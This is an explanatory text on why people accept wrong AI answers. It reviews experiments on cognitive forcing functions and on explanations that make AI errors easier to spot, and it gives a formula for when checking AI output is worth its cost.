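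### Why people accept a wrong answer

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. One explanation from psychology is that people make most decisions quickly, using rules of thumb, because careful reasoning takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people therefore decide whether to follow an AI system based on a general impression of its competence, without assessing each suggestion.

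An explanation may increase trust whether or not it is sound. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such research, concludes that features that make an answer easier to check have different effects from features that make it look more authoritative.

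People were in the habit of accepting software's suggestions before chatbots existed. Panko describes an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they often accepted its incorrect suggestions.

AI advice can also make people more confident in a mistake. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot gave faulty advice, their accuracy fell to about 31%, but having access to it still raised their confidence.

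Warning people about AI errors may reduce a biased AI's influence on their decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found this in three experiments set in a medical context. But Virk and Liu's participants received a warning with every task and still missed serious flaws, perhaps because a warning can make people doubt an answer without helping them find what is wrong with it.

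### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested a stronger measure, the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Doctors use similar methods, such as a checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour, so people had to look at the photograph to find the ingredient the AI had missed.

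Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

Each person used two of the designs in the study, which also included a version without AI. The table shows the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

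| Result | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing made no significant difference to performance across all the questions. Judging from the figures, about 67% of people were right with the forcing designs when the AI was right, compared with about 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs therefore seem to have led people to reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

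People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among these people and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant.

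Later studies have not consistently found the same benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on AI plans, which many agents now present for approval. Their 214 participants each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it. Before giving a final verdict, participants did one of four things:

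- They identified an assumption behind a step of the plan.
- They considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed.
- They answered both kinds of question.
- They clicked a button to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest among people who identified an assumption and highest among those who considered a change to the plan. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the people who only clicked the button. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but their further analysis weakens the case for it. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, they found that this question was associated with lower odds of an accurate review than the button alone (odds ratio 0.45). Participants considered the question about changes more helpful.

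De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most of this research also covers only a single session. Someone who answers the same question before every monthly report may soon answer it without thinking.

### Making the check easier

Another theory is that people over-rely on AI when checking its work takes more effort than they expect it to be worth. If so, an AI's explanation helps only if checking it is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

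Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also displayed its route, and when it was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers varied the effort and the reward:

- **Harder mazes.** Displaying the route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves. On the largest mazes, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance.
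- **Harder explanations.** A route written out as "left, up, right" and so on was no better than having no explanation. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the maze displayed the route as a highlighted line.
- **More obvious mistakes.** In one version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who used this version accepted a wrong suggestion.
- **Higher pay.** People relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

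In the last study, people could give up some of their pay for an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted route than for a written one, and more on medium mazes than on small ones.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations that left part of the answer for the person to work out, in two studies on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting text. According to AI Watchdog, these partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. This fits the maze results, since a complete solution is easier to check than a partial one.

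The blue line is more like an automatic test than an ordinary explanation. Software could draw it because every maze has the same rule that nobody may cross a wall. No such rule exists for a missing holiday or an ambiguous definition of profit. Vasconcelos and colleagues also used explanations that always revealed the mistake, but a model's explanation of its data work may be vague or false.

### When is a check worth its cost?

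A simple formula combines these influences. Let *p* be the chance that a result contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A check prevents the fraction *d* of that loss, assuming that the person then repairs the error correctly. It is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a report has a 10% chance of containing an error that would cost £1,000, and a check has a 50% chance of finding it. The check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £50. If the reviewer's time costs £30 an hour, £50 pays for an hour and 40 minutes of checking.

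| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 50% | £1,000 | £50 |
| Display that helps people find more errors | 10% | 80% | £1,000 | £80 |
| More reliable AI | 1% | 50% | £1,000 | £5 |
| More reliable AI, higher stakes | 1% | 50% | £100,000 | £500 |

A better display can raise *d*, lower *c*, or both. If checking the first report by reading code took two and a half hours, it would cost £75 and not be worth doing. A display that cut the time to 20 minutes would reduce the cost to £10, making the check worthwhile even if it found no more errors. The evidence that displays raise *d* is weaker, since the studies of WaitGPT, ColDeco, Pista and Stepwise did not clearly show that people found more errors.

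The formula also gives the value of extra reviewers. With Panko's detection rates and the same 10% chance of a £1,000 error, one inspector is worth up to £63 and a group of three up to £83. The two extra people add only £20, so they are seldom worth their time on a routine report. If the error would cost £100,000, they would add £2,000.

The value of a check depends on who bears the loss. A check worth £50 to the company is worth only £5 to an employee who would bear a tenth of the £1,000 loss. Rewards can help, but only partly. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary on experiments by Shaw and Nave, reports that financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%.

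Colleagues' habits may also affect whether people check AI output. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which checking collapsed when workers could see others using AI output without checking it, but almost everyone checked when they could easily see others doing so. The simulation has not yet been fitted to data from real workplaces.

As AI systems become more reliable, people have less incentive to check their work. If 10% of reports contain an error and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it, the reviewer finds an error in one of every 20 reports on average. If only 1% of reports contain an error, this falls to one in every 200, and the other 199 checks seem wasted. Skipping the check can then be reasonable if a mistake would cost £1,000, because the expected loss per report is only £10, but it is a poor choice if a mistake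 would cost £100,000.

Reviewers may also become less attentive when errors are rare, which would lower *d*. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after approving many safe ones.

People seldom know *p*, and a silent error gives them no reason to revise their estimate. If 10% of reports are wrong and each check finds half of the errors, a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding no errors in ten reports. That reviewer could easily conclude that the system is reliable and stop checking.

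Very cheap checks are worthwhile even when errors are rare. Adding up the shop's six orders and comparing the sum with the report takes about a minute, or £0.50 of the owner's time. This check is almost certain to reveal a missing order. If a missing order would cost £1,000, the check pays for itself even if only one report in 2,000 omits an order.
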